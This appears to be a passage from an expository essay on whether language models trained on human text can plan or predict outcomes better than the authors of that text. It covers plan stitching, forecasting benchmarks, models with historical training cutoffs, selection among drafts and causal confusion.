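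The paper concludes that learning the unseen connections would raise the training loss. This holds for the simplified transformer because it adds a score for the current place to a score for the destination, so a change meant for new routes also affects familiar ones. A more flexible network could in principle learn the joined routes without predicting the examples less accurately, but training would not favor this because it would not lower the loss.

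Writing their routes one place at a time didn't help the models in these tests, because even the first step depends on knowing where the whole route leads. It would be more useful to write "B leads to C, so get to B first" before starting the route, which would split the problem into two familiar ones. Wang and colleagues leave written reasoning of this kind to future work.

Research on stitching has produced similar results for imitators that learn from recorded actions. In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) compare stitching to reaching a new tourist sight from an airport. A traveller only needs to find the taxi stand, because a taxi can go anywhere from there. They trained two imitation methods, including the Decision Transformer, on recorded movement through simulated mazes. Each demonstrator had stayed in one region, and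 the imitators had to travel from one region to another.

Both methods struggled. Ten times as much data barely improved the Decision Transformer, and adding layers had no effect. Imitation methods like these had done well on maze tests meant to require stitching, but Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start and goal pairs in those tests were already in the training data.

Adding examples of joining did help. The researchers took a record of a demonstrator heading for some goal and looked for another record that passed close to that goal. Then they relabelled the first record as the start of a trip to a later point in the second. For the two traders, this would mean relabelling the trip from the coast to the river town as the first leg of a journey across the mountains. Performance on unseen combinations improved by up to a factor of 2.5. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and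 Supervised Learning with $Q$-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) instead improves stitching by having the imitator estimate its chance of reaching the goal and act to maximise it. This goes beyond imitation because it chooses actions by their estimated results.

### Choosing where two plans meet

Two points in a maze are close if their coordinates are close. It is harder to tell whether one written plan can continue from where another ends. Suppose the first trader reached the river town with exhausted mules and the second left it with fresh ones. Both journals name the same town, but the joined plan would fail in the mountains. A model would have to notice that the condition of the mules matters, even if neither journal mentions it.

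A planner also has to find the meeting point. A two-hop question identifies what to look up first, in this case the screenwriter, but a request to get goods across the mountains doesn't mention the river town. If every situation allows 20 next steps, there are 8,000 three-step plans. Writing out a plan's steps makes it easier to follow but doesn't show which plan to try, and people who publish plans seldom record how they searched for them.

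If the two traders met, they could find the full route in one conversation. A model that joins their journals therefore plans better than the best single author, but not necessarily better than the best human team. A model's advantage is greater when the relevant knowledge is spread over hundreds of authors who will never meet.

A model joins separate pieces of knowledge best when it writes out the intermediate steps and has seen many examples of similar connections. Getting it to write the steps is easy, because a user can ask for them. Examples are plentiful for fields that people already combine, such as engineering and accounting in large construction projects, but scarce for fields that nobody has connected, where a good plan is most likely to have gone unnoticed. There, a model probably has to rely on written steps, and something in the prompt or in its own text has to bring the two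 fields together first.

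## Predicting outcomes that the authors did not foresee

Voting, conditioning and joining all draw on knowledge that at least one author already had. But people also write about outcomes that nobody knew beforehand, such as who won a battle or whether a drug worked. They need no foresight because they write after the event. A model has to predict the report before reading it, and it will do this better if it has learned how such things usually turn out. Training on text might therefore teach a model outcome prediction, which means estimating what will happen if somebody follows a given plan, and it might become better at this than the planners.

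### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, made the best-known version of this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argues that the intelligence needed to predict all the text on the internet isn't limited to that of the smartest person who wrote any of it, because a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the writer.

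One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list of numbers, each the product of two primes and each followed by those primes. Anyone can write an entry by choosing two primes, such as 89 and 97, multiplying them and putting the product, 8,633, in front. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to work out the factors. If the primes have hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage it either. The example only shows that text that is easy to write can be almost impossible to predict.

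Some of his other examples are closer to planning. The results section of a scientific paper reports what the researchers observed, and a news story may report an event that no human could have predicted. People also spend hours or days on text that a model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. This last example supports the case for superhuman planning less than the others do, because it shows that the training task is hard but also gives a reason why a model might do it badly. A committee that spent six months on a plan could try out and discard dozens of ideas, but the training text includes only the final version.

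Yudkowsky also distinguishes making a mistake from predicting one. To predict which mistake someone will make, an observer has to know that person well. An observer who then plays that person on stage and makes the same mistakes isn't necessarily as prone to them.

### The plan and the result on the same page

Seventy of the hundred commanders in the earlier example attacked, although only 20 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 60 per cent of withdrawals. A model trained on histories of their battles learns to copy their preference for attacking.

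Training has a different effect on the word that names the result. A model that ignores the decision can do no better than assign success a probability of 32 per cent in every case, which gives an average loss of 0.627. A model that has learned how each decision tends to turn out assigns success a probability of 20 per cent after an attack and 60 per cent after a withdrawal. Its average loss is 0.552, so training favours it. With enough data, the network will write "attack" in most of its plans and also predict that most attacks will fail.

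No commander had to know these success rates, and neither did any historian. Each historian only had to report one result correctly.

The incentive is weak, though. The improvement of 0.075 on a single word lowers the average loss over a 2,000-token account by less than 0.00004. The true reduction is probably larger, because a defeat also affects many of the words that follow it. Even so, a network with limited capacity may reduce its loss more by learning a historian's favourite phrases than by learning why attacks fail. The incentive disappears when a text gives the result before the plan.

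### What the critics accepted and what they did not

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion but objected to a step in the argument. Yudkowsky had called it a mathematical truth that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Kulveit pointed out that human brains also predict the signals from their own senses, and that doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting text perfectly. Comparing the difficulty of the two tasks therefore requires specifying a level of performance for each. At the levels people and models actually reach, the comparison isn't very informative, because people can't predict text as well as GPT-4 did and GPT-4 couldn't do everything a person does.

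Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't meant to compare the two tasks when both are done perfectly, and that such a claim would be false. He was answering people who say that a model trained to imitate human text has no reason to develop abilities that humans lack. Kulveit did not dispute his answer to them. Kulveit's objection is a good reason to drop the slogan about being human, but it does not weaken the argument about results sections.

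Another critic doubted that the argument matters in practice, because showing that perfect prediction would require superhuman ability doesn't show that a network of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, will get anywhere near it. Defenders of the post replied that it was meant to refute a claim of impossibility, not to show that models would get that far. That is a fair defence, but it means we can't use the argument to judge how good models will be at predicting outcomes. Shlegeris and colleagues measured models' lead over people in guessing web text, but we can't judge it from that either, because most words in a web page have nothing to do with how a plan turned out.

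The most important objection for planning is that a model that perfectly predicts a mediocre strategist will still write mediocre plans, no matter what it knows about outcomes. A user can get that knowledge by asking the model what happened after someone followed a given plan, and could then use the answers to choose among plans.

### Planners who are all too optimistic

Predicting outcomes differs from voting, for example, when nearly all planners make the same mistake. In this example with invented figures, a hundred firms each plan to replace their accounting software in 10 months, and the projects turn out as follows.

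| Months taken | Number of projects |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 30 |
| 15 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 10 |

A vote among the plans and their average both give 10 months. But only 10 per cent of the projects finished on time. The average project took 16.1 months, and a manager who wanted a 90 per cent chance of meeting the deadline would have to allow 20 months.

A model can learn this from audits, post-mortems and news reports that give both the planned and the actual duration. Training on text such as "planned duration 10 months, actual duration" rewards the model for spreading its probabilities as in the table. The model can therefore learn a realistic estimate even if none of the planners were realistic. Whether a user gets that estimate depends on the prompt. A model asked to write a project plan will probably put 10 months, because project plans do, but it may put 16 if asked to continue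 an auditor's report.

The records must also be reasonably representative. Suppose journalists and auditors are ten times as likely to write about a project that took 30 months as about any of the others. The 30-month projects then make up 53 per cent of the records in the model's training text instead of 10, and the average recorded duration rises to 22.7 months. A model that learned from these records would overestimate how long projects take, where the planners had underestimated it.

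Even with perfect records, the model in this example has surpassed only the people who wrote the plans. An analyst who collected the same hundred reports could calculate the same average in an afternoon. A model is more likely to outperform analysts when the evidence consists of many weak patterns in more documents than anyone could read, as it does in the scientific literature.

### Neuroscience results

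*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with experts on a test called BrainBench. For each of 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, neuroscientists wrote a second version that kept the background and methods but changed the result, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The task was to pick the real abstract.

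The 171 human participants, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, were right 63.4 per cent of the time. Counting only the answers from people in the top fifth for self-reported expertise on the question raised the figure to 66.2 per cent. The language models averaged 81.4 per cent, and each beat the human average.

The researchers calculated how surprising each version was to the model and counted the less surprising one as its choice, so the model didn't have to answer a question. Their measure, perplexity, is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, so the test directly uses what pretraining teaches. Base models did better than versions of the same models that were trained further for conversation, so the models' lead can't be due to that training. Extra training in next-token prediction on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers raised one model's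 score by 3 percentage points.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the real abstracts in training and found no sign of it. The models also scored no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones. A fairly small model that the researchers trained from scratch on published neuroscience papers, without preprints or any of the test items, also outperformed the experts. This is the best evidence here that next-token prediction alone can make a model better than specialists at predicting results.

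This finding is only evidence about choosing between two finished abstracts. Small inconsistencies may give an edited abstract away, although the researchers checked for them. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the altered results, which suggests that they had been comparing the results with the methods. But hiding the rest of the abstract would also hide inconsistencies between its parts.

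A follow-up study, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), found that models trained on text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench. This may seem to show that the test has little to do with prediction, since such a model reads the conclusions before the methods. But if M is the description of the methods and R the results, probability theory gives

$$P(M)\,P(R|M) = P(R)\,P(M|R)$$

A perfect model would assign an abstract the same probability whether it predicted the text forward or backward. Both versions describe the same methods, so the version with the higher total probability also has the more probable result given those methods. The finding does suggest that models can do well on this test without following the order in which a scientist would reason.

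The models also made different mistakes from the experts. The correlation between an item's difficulty for models and its difficulty for people was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between models. Combining a model's judgement with a person's might therefore be more accurate than using either alone. A vote among several models would help less, because they tend to be wrong about the same items.

### Which research idea works better

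Choosing between two untested ideas is closer to what a planner does. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, removed the results from the descriptions and asked which method would do better on a set of benchmarks. They criticise the BrainBench task as easy, because even a 7-billion-parameter model can score over 80 per cent on it after some extra training.

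They trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for papers from before June 2024, the model's knowledge cutoff. On 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea published after that date, it was right 77 per cent of the time.

For the comparison with people, 25 researchers made predictions on 45 pairs in their own areas, with five researchers to each pair. The majority of the five was right about 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), and the system was right about 29 (64.4 per cent). Wen and colleagues also picked the researcher who had done best on each topic, and this group was right about 27 pairs. The system was therefore seven pairs ahead of the majority vote but only two ahead of the best researchers, who had the advantage of being selected for their results on the same questions.

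The test also included 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas, so the system could not have remembered the results. It got 21 of them right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time, so this part of the evidence is encouraging but weak.

Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent, even with access to the same papers. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in either order, and counted an answer as wrong if it changed. Independent random guesses would score only 25 per cent on this test. Wen and colleagues describe scores like GPT-4.1's as no better than random guessing, but the untrained model may have been better at predicting outcomes than that. Asking for answers in words may also have affected its score. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, who read their models' probabilities directly, warn that asking a model in words can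 give less reliable judgements.

The model probably also improved because pretraining puts so little weight on outcomes. In Wen's additional training, the entire loss depended on predicting which idea had won. Training the model to write out its reasoning before the answer left its accuracy at 48 per cent. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was poor because the model had written it itself before it could do the task well. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo improved only from 45 to 54 per cent on the same training data, so the examples were not enough without a capable model.

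More recent work also suggests that records of outcomes matter a great deal. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that fairly small models trained on comparisons of research ideas matched or beat leading general models. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used over 2,600 records of AI experiments that had taken more than 171,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. Giving models knowledge from real experiments improved their rankings of untried changes, and could help more than switching models or allowing longer reasoning. Much of this knowledge is missing from ordinary text because researchers seldom publish all their failed experiments.

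### How people will react

Many plans depend on how other people respond. A model can predict some of these responses by imitating the people involved. If it accurately imitates a thousand ordinary customers reading an advertisement, their combined responses predict how well the advertisement will do, though none of the customers could have predicted that.

In the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. They gave GPT-4 the material that participants had seen and prompted it to answer as people with various ages, levels of education and political views. They then calculated the predicted effect as the difference between the simulated answers under two conditions. The correlation between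 predicted and actual effects was 0.85, which equalled or surpassed that of human forecasters.

The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in *Nature* in July 2026 and covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It describes the model's accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that were unpublished and not online when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain the result.

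GPT-4 consistently overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* in the German newspaper taz. Human forecasters made the same kind of error. A correlation doesn't reveal it, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. But the error could easily mislead a planner. If a campaign is worth its cost only when it shifts opinion by at least 3 points, a planner who sees a predicted shift of 4 would go ahead, and would waste the money if the actual shift was 2. If the error is always close to a factor of two, halving the predictions will correct it, but the planner needs past results to check that.

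Correlations were lower for another 15 studies, each of which tested many interventions at once, but they were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 also did about as well as experts on a single large experiment about emotions and gender. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

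These tests differ in how much of the result we can attribute to pretraining.

| Test | Help beyond pretraining | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience abstracts | None for the base models, which beat the chat versions | 81.4% correct | 63.4% correct |
| AI research ideas, 45 pairs | Commercial model, training on 6,000 outcomes, paper search | 64.4% correct | 48.9% for a vote of five experts |
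| US survey experiments | Commercial model, simulated participants | Correlation 0.85 | Equal or lower |
| Emotions and gender experiment | Commercial model | Correlation 0.89 | Correlation 0.87 |

Only the first row is a clear test of what imitation can teach. It is also the least demanding test, because the model only has to choose between two results that someone else has written. All four rows concern experiments that researchers could finish and report, usually after many similar experiments. A merger or a war has far fewer precedents, and if the argument from chaos is right, nobody can predict its distant effects well.

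### Models that have never read about the future

A model tested on historical strategy has probably already read what happened. If a current model is asked to act as an adviser in 1913 and say whether Europe is heading for war, it may give an impressive answer from memory. Researchers call this problem lookahead bias. The cleanest way to avoid it is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and then test it on what came later.

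Several groups have built such models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists others. TiMaGPT is a set of twelve small models with cutoff years from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. Their makers wanted forecasting models that had not been trained on text from the period being forecast. The Ranke-4B models have various cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946.

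Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913, almost all from books in Harvard's library. They then measured the model's surprisal, or how improbable it rates a text, on descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Surprisal rose for events after the cutoff date in models with historical cutoffs, but stayed fairly level across the centuries in a modern model.

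Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, measured surprise in a larger model, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on text from before 1931. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes their report that surprise increased for events after the cutoff, particularly those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

These measurements show that the cutoffs mostly work, but they aren't good tests of foresight, since a description of a moon landing could surprise a model with a 1930 cutoff either because the model considers the event unlikely or because the words are unfamiliar. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues also note that talkie can correctly name the American president in 1936, which suggests that some text from after the cutoff got into its training data.

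When people ask talkie directly about the future, it answers much as someone in 1930 would. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it answers that a second world war is unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. These forecasts are poor, but the model may still have learned something about how alliances and arms races tend to end. A question about the future prompts it to predict what someone in 1930 would have said, just as a request for a project plan prompts a model to give the usual 10 months.

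A better test would copy BrainBench's design. Researchers could write two accounts of how a crisis after the cutoff ended, one true and one false, using only words that were common at the time, and check which one the model rates as more likely. They could then compare the model's choices with forecasts that diplomats and newspapers published before the event. Levine and colleagues say they are still developing ways to measure how well such models forecast, and how accuracy depends on model size and how far ahead the model predicts.

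A poor result would be hard to interpret at present, because the historical models are weak in general. The 1913 model correctly answered 43 per cent of a set of easy school science questions, while a modern model with about half as many parameters correctly answered 77 per cent. A good result would be more informative, because if a model that had read nothing after 1913 predicted the following decade better than the people who lived through it, next-token prediction would have produced strategic foresight that the writers of its training text lacked.

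## Choosing among plans by their predicted outcome

A model can predict that most attacks will fail and still write "attack" in most of its plans, because the commanders it learned from usually attacked. Its predictions help only if someone uses them to choose among plans. Usually, the model writes many candidate plans, predicts how each would turn out and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome. The system repeats this at each stage, starting from what has actually happened.

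In the earlier example of a hundred commanders, seventy attacked and thirty withdrew, with success rates of 20 and 60 per cent. A model that writes one plan succeeds 32 per cent of the time. If it writes five and keeps the one with the best predicted result, at least one of the five is a withdrawal 83 per cent of the time, and the success rate rises to 53 per cent. With ten drafts it is 59 per cent. Asking the same model for a successful plan gave only 42.5 per cent, because attacking was common among the commanders and so the model still often proposed it. When the model chooses among drafts, a plan's popularity affects only whether it appears among them.

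Proposition 1 doesn't rule this out, because it assumes pure imitation, where the user takes the first plan the model writes instead of choosing among several.

### Simulating a step before taking it

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built a system called WebDreamer that applies the procedure to tasks on websites, such as shopping. It works as follows:

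1. A language model looks at the current page, proposes several actions and discards the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, a model briefly describes how the page would change.
3. A model rates each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages several such ratings.
4. The program carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page that results and starts again.

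An alternative called tree search carries out the actions and goes back if they don't lead to the goal. That works on a test copy of a website, which the researchers can reset, but an order placed with a real shop may be impossible to undo. The same is true of steps in a business strategy, so a planner has to predict the outcome of any step it can't undo before taking it.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each method completed. The reactive system chooses its next action without simulating the results.

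| Method | Copies of three websites | Live websites, 100 tasks | Live websites, 104 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Tree search | 26.2 | not possible | not possible |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o predicts | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, small model predicts | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer, small model trained on web actions predicts | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

When GPT-4o predicted the outcomes, selection led to about 30 more completed tasks out of 437. Selection helped on only one of the three sets when an untrained small model made the predictions, so the benefit depends heavily on their quality. Looking one step ahead worked better than looking further.

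GPT-4o is long out of date, and its training went beyond imitation. Gu and colleagues also compared their system only with other automated methods. Their results show that a language model's predictions can improve its choices, but not that those choices are better than a person's.

### How much selection gains

A short calculation shows how good the predictions must be to take a model past its authors. Let Q be a plan's true quality, measured in standard deviations above the average human plan, and let V be the model's estimate, scaled in the same way. Assume that the two are jointly normal with correlation r, which means that both follow bell curves and that a plan with estimate V has an average quality of rV. The program keeps the draft with the highest V. If $m_N$ is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard bell curve, the chosen plan's average quality is

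$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{chosen}}] = r\, m_N$$

| Drafts | Perfect judge (r = 1) | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.89 | 2.43 |

With 100 drafts and a correlation of 0.5 between estimated and actual quality, the chosen plan lies 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, near the 89th percentile of authors. With a correlation of 0.8, it lies 2.0 above, near the 98th percentile. If 100 people each wrote a plan, the best would average 2.5 above. To match that, a model would need about 700 drafts at a correlation of 0.8, or about two million at 0.5. The two million figure means little, because nobody knows whether quality and estimates follow bell curves that far out.

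Under these assumptions, a judge with an r of 0.44 picks the better of two plans 64 per cent of the time, and a judge with an r of 0.75 does so 77 per cent of the time. After extra training on outcomes, Wen's system scored the same 64 and 77 per cent on its two main tests with AI research ideas.

The best of 100 plans is a demanding standard for the model, because somebody would have to identify that plan. A committee whose judgements had a correlation of 0.5 with quality would get 1.25 from the same 100 plans, as the model does. A plan may also be the best because its author happened to suit that situation. If authors' lasting skill accounts for half of the variance in quality, the best of 100 authors will average only 2.5 × √0.5, or about 1.8, over many situations. A model with r at 0.8 would average 2.0, which would meet Zhang and colleagues' definition of transcendence.

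Choosing again at each stage can improve the result a great deal. Suppose a plan has four independent, equally important stages, and the model picks from 100 options at each with r at 0.5. Each choice gains 1.25 standard deviations for that stage, or 5.0 across all four. The standard deviation for complete plans is only √4 = 2 times that of a single stage, so the result is 2.5 standard deviations above the average plan. Choosing once among 400 complete plans would give about 1.5. The advantage shrinks if the same authors tend to do well at every stage, or if nobody can judge an early stage without knowing the later ones.

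However, the formula assumes that the drafts vary as much as human plans do. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts from preference-tuned models. On average, a quarter of a model's answers shared a passage about a sentence long, and many followed the same outline. If drafts vary only half as much as human plans, and the errors in the model's estimates stay the same size, the gain from 100 drafts with r at 0.8 falls from 2.0 to about 0.7.

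Preference tuning also made the models worse at predicting text, and they remained worse than their base models even after further training on that text. Li and colleagues suggest that a general system might combine one model that acts with another that predicts. For planning, a base model could write varied draft plans and predict their outcomes, and a tuned model could carry out the chosen plan.

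### Why the winning plan disappoints

The plan with the highest estimated value is usually one whose value has been overestimated. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that its true value will be lower than its estimate on average, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that across all the plans they are neither too high nor too low on average. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, the average shortfall is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

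The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, but the drop is less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In their 2007 correction, if the true values of three options lie one standard deviation of error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, instead of the 0.22 originally published, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. If they lie two standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.21 and the decision-maker picks the best option 92 per cent of the time.

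In the calculation with 100 drafts, an unbiased estimate equals the plan's quality plus an independent error. The estimate for the chosen plan then averages $m_N/r$, while its true quality averages $r\,m_N$. With r at 0.5, the plan with the highest estimate out of ten has an average estimate of 3.1 and an average true quality of 0.8. Out of 1,000 plans, these averages rise to 6.5 and 1.6. Writing more drafts therefore improves the chosen plan but also increases how much its estimate overstates its quality. A board that approves any plan with an estimate above 2 would approve both of these, although their true quality is below 2 on average.

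Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge using Bayes' rule. Here that means multiplying every estimate by r², which is a quarter when r is 0.5. This gives the board a realistic figure, but the ranking stays the same because every estimate shrinks by the same proportion.

The ranking changes when some estimates are more reliable than others. One reader of the forum post gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins, and its label is exact. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box holds.

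A language model's estimates are probably like the nine labels when a plan is unlike anything in its training text. A program that keeps the plan with the highest estimate will therefore tend to favour strange plans that the model has misjudged. Correcting for reliability shifts the choice back towards familiar plans, which helps protect users from bad strange ones. But any plan better than everything people have tried is probably unfamiliar too, so the correction will also reject some excellent plans.

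### Plans that people chose for reasons

The errors in the estimates discussed so far have been random. Text about plans also produces a systematic error, because people chose their plans for reasons the text may not mention. For example, a general may have attacked because he already had the advantage.

Suppose half of all armies are strong and half are weak, and only their own generals know which. Generals with strong armies attack 90 per cent of the time, and generals with weak ones attack 10 per cent of the time. Attacks succeed 80 per cent of the time for strong armies and 20 per cent for weak ones, while withdrawing saves any army 60 per cent of the time. Nine attackers in ten are strong, so 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 per cent of the attacks in the histories succeed. A model that has learned these success rates correctly will rate attacking above withdrawing. But if a general who doesn't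 know his army's strength follows that advice, he succeeds only 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if he withdraws.

Statisticians write the two quantities as

$$P(\text{success}\mid \text{attack}) = \sum_s P(\text{success}\mid \text{attack}, s)\,P(s\mid \text{attack})$$

$$P(\text{success}\mid do(\text{attack})) = \sum_s P(\text{success}\mid \text{attack}, s)\,P(s)$$

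where s is the army's strength and "do" means that somebody imposes the action from outside instead of observing who chose it. Next-token prediction on histories rewards a model for learning the first quantity, and a planner needs the second. More histories of the same kind would only make the estimate of 74 per cent more precise.

The essay *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis* builds a general case on this difference. Its example is someone who wears shorts and buys ice cream on sunny days. A model given data on the clothes and purchases but not the weather could predict the ice cream purchases well, and might then recommend shorts as a way to sell ice cream. The essay argues that larger models and more varied data won't reliably remove such errors, and that the errors will show up when people use a predictor to make decisions, because its actions create situations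 that the data never contained. On this view, a model trained only on text will have a weak grasp of causes and will therefore plan poorly. A child, by contrast, learns about causes partly by pushing things and seeing what happens. The essay expresses more confidence that the problem would keep systems from reasoning with human concepts than that it would keep them from becoming highly competent.

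### Treating one's own choice as evidence

The error gets worse when the model writes the plan itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, but not told what the expert knew, learns that whichever box someone opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will win.

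This would make selection useless. The model would predict a prize for both boxes, so its estimates would not correlate with the true results, and it would do no better than chance even if it compared a thousand drafts.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambler with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert in the records plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If a model treats its own choice of a machine as the expert's, it multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any other, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss then cuts those odds to a third, which still leaves them twice as high as before the play. In two of three runs, such a model mostly repeated a bad choice. When the calculation treated the model's plays as interventions, so that only the payouts counted as evidence,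 the model came to favour the best machine in all three runs.

In general, demonstrations alone can't teach a model to make this correction, because the records don't show what the expert knew. But Ortega and colleagues add that the effect is small when the model's other observations show most of what the expert knew. A user can therefore reduce the problem by putting the relevant facts into the prompt, such as the size and supplies of both armies. The user could also say that a distant ministry had ordered the attack without knowing the army's strength. A model with a good understanding of causes should then predict that the attack would succeed about half the time, instead of 74 per cent of the time.

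*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar error about the steps still to come. In one game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart at the start wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the time after starting with a diamond, because they need two more diamonds to win. A model that judges first steps by these players' results will therefore choose the heart. Judging complete plans avoids the mistake, since three diamonds always win, but a complete plan for anything complicated rarely has past results to judge it by.

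Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results removes both kinds of error in the limit. In the card game, a model conditioned on winning starts with a diamond a third of the time. This rises to half after one round of retraining, then to two thirds and four fifths after the next two. This is no longer imitation of human plans, because the new data come from the model's own attempts.

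### What text teaches about causes

The main reply to the causal argument is that text contains much more than records of what people chose. It also reports experiments, in which somebody imposed an action and wrote down the result, and explains why things happen. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental, rather than merely observational, for someone who only reads the paper.

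Researchers tested whether a system could learn to experiment just by imitating an experimenter. In each episode, five variables influenced one another in a new pattern. An expert changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to raise a chosen variable as far as possible. The researchers trained a network to imitate the expert by behaviour cloning, with no reward signal. The variable D never influenced E in training but was a major influence on it in the test, and the network had to discover this from its own experiments. Its results were close to the best possible, and its choices matched the expert's much better than simple rules based on correlations did.

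Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base language model, did something similar. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. After four worked examples that involved only two of these properties, it could choose suitable experiments and use the results when the third determined the reward. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning, and the researchers had selected the examples that worked best. In a related test, explanations helped a network learn which of three properties mattered when the training data alone could not have shown it.

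These results refute the claim that passive training can never teach a system to find causes. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that it works as well as learning by acting, and their worlds had only a few variables and no feedback loops, unlike an economy. In the discussion under the causal confusion essay, one reader said that he too had learned science from books and papers, without running controlled experiments. One of the essay's defenders answered that models would probably learn to imitate human talk about causes, but doubted they would learn to reason about causes robustly.

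Better data can also reduce the problem without changing the training method. Gu and colleagues trained a small model for WebDreamer on 3.1 million examples of largely random clicks and other actions on web pages, each with a description of what changed. No hidden knowledge guided those actions, so the changes that followed were good evidence of what the actions caused. The training used ordinary next-token prediction and raised the system's success rate on all three sets of tasks.

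Nobody can collect data on 3.1 million random mergers, but some business plans can be tested on a small scale. A retailer can try two prices in two similar towns, and a model that has learned how to experiment could design the trial and use the result to choose between plans. A government considering an invasion cannot run such a trial, so a model advising it has to rely on historians' often conflicting explanations of why earlier invasions failed.

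## What written plans leave out, and errors that build up

Most writing about plans leaves out the alternatives that the planners considered and rejected. Historians studying a failed invasion, for example, can read the orders and dispatches, but usually not the conversations in which the general's staff discussed other plans and dropped them. These gaps are one reason a model that learns from such writing might plan worse than the people who wrote it. Training on finished plans can also teach a model the wrong skill, and even a model that has learned the right one may make too many small errors to complete a long plan.

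### The thinking behind a plan

A company that decided to build a warehouse in Poland may have spent a month considering Hungary, then rejected it after a phone call from a supplier. The published plan gives only the reasons for choosing Poland, and the call may not be recorded anywhere. Private information like this also misleads a model about causes, as in the example of the generals who knew the strength of their own armies.

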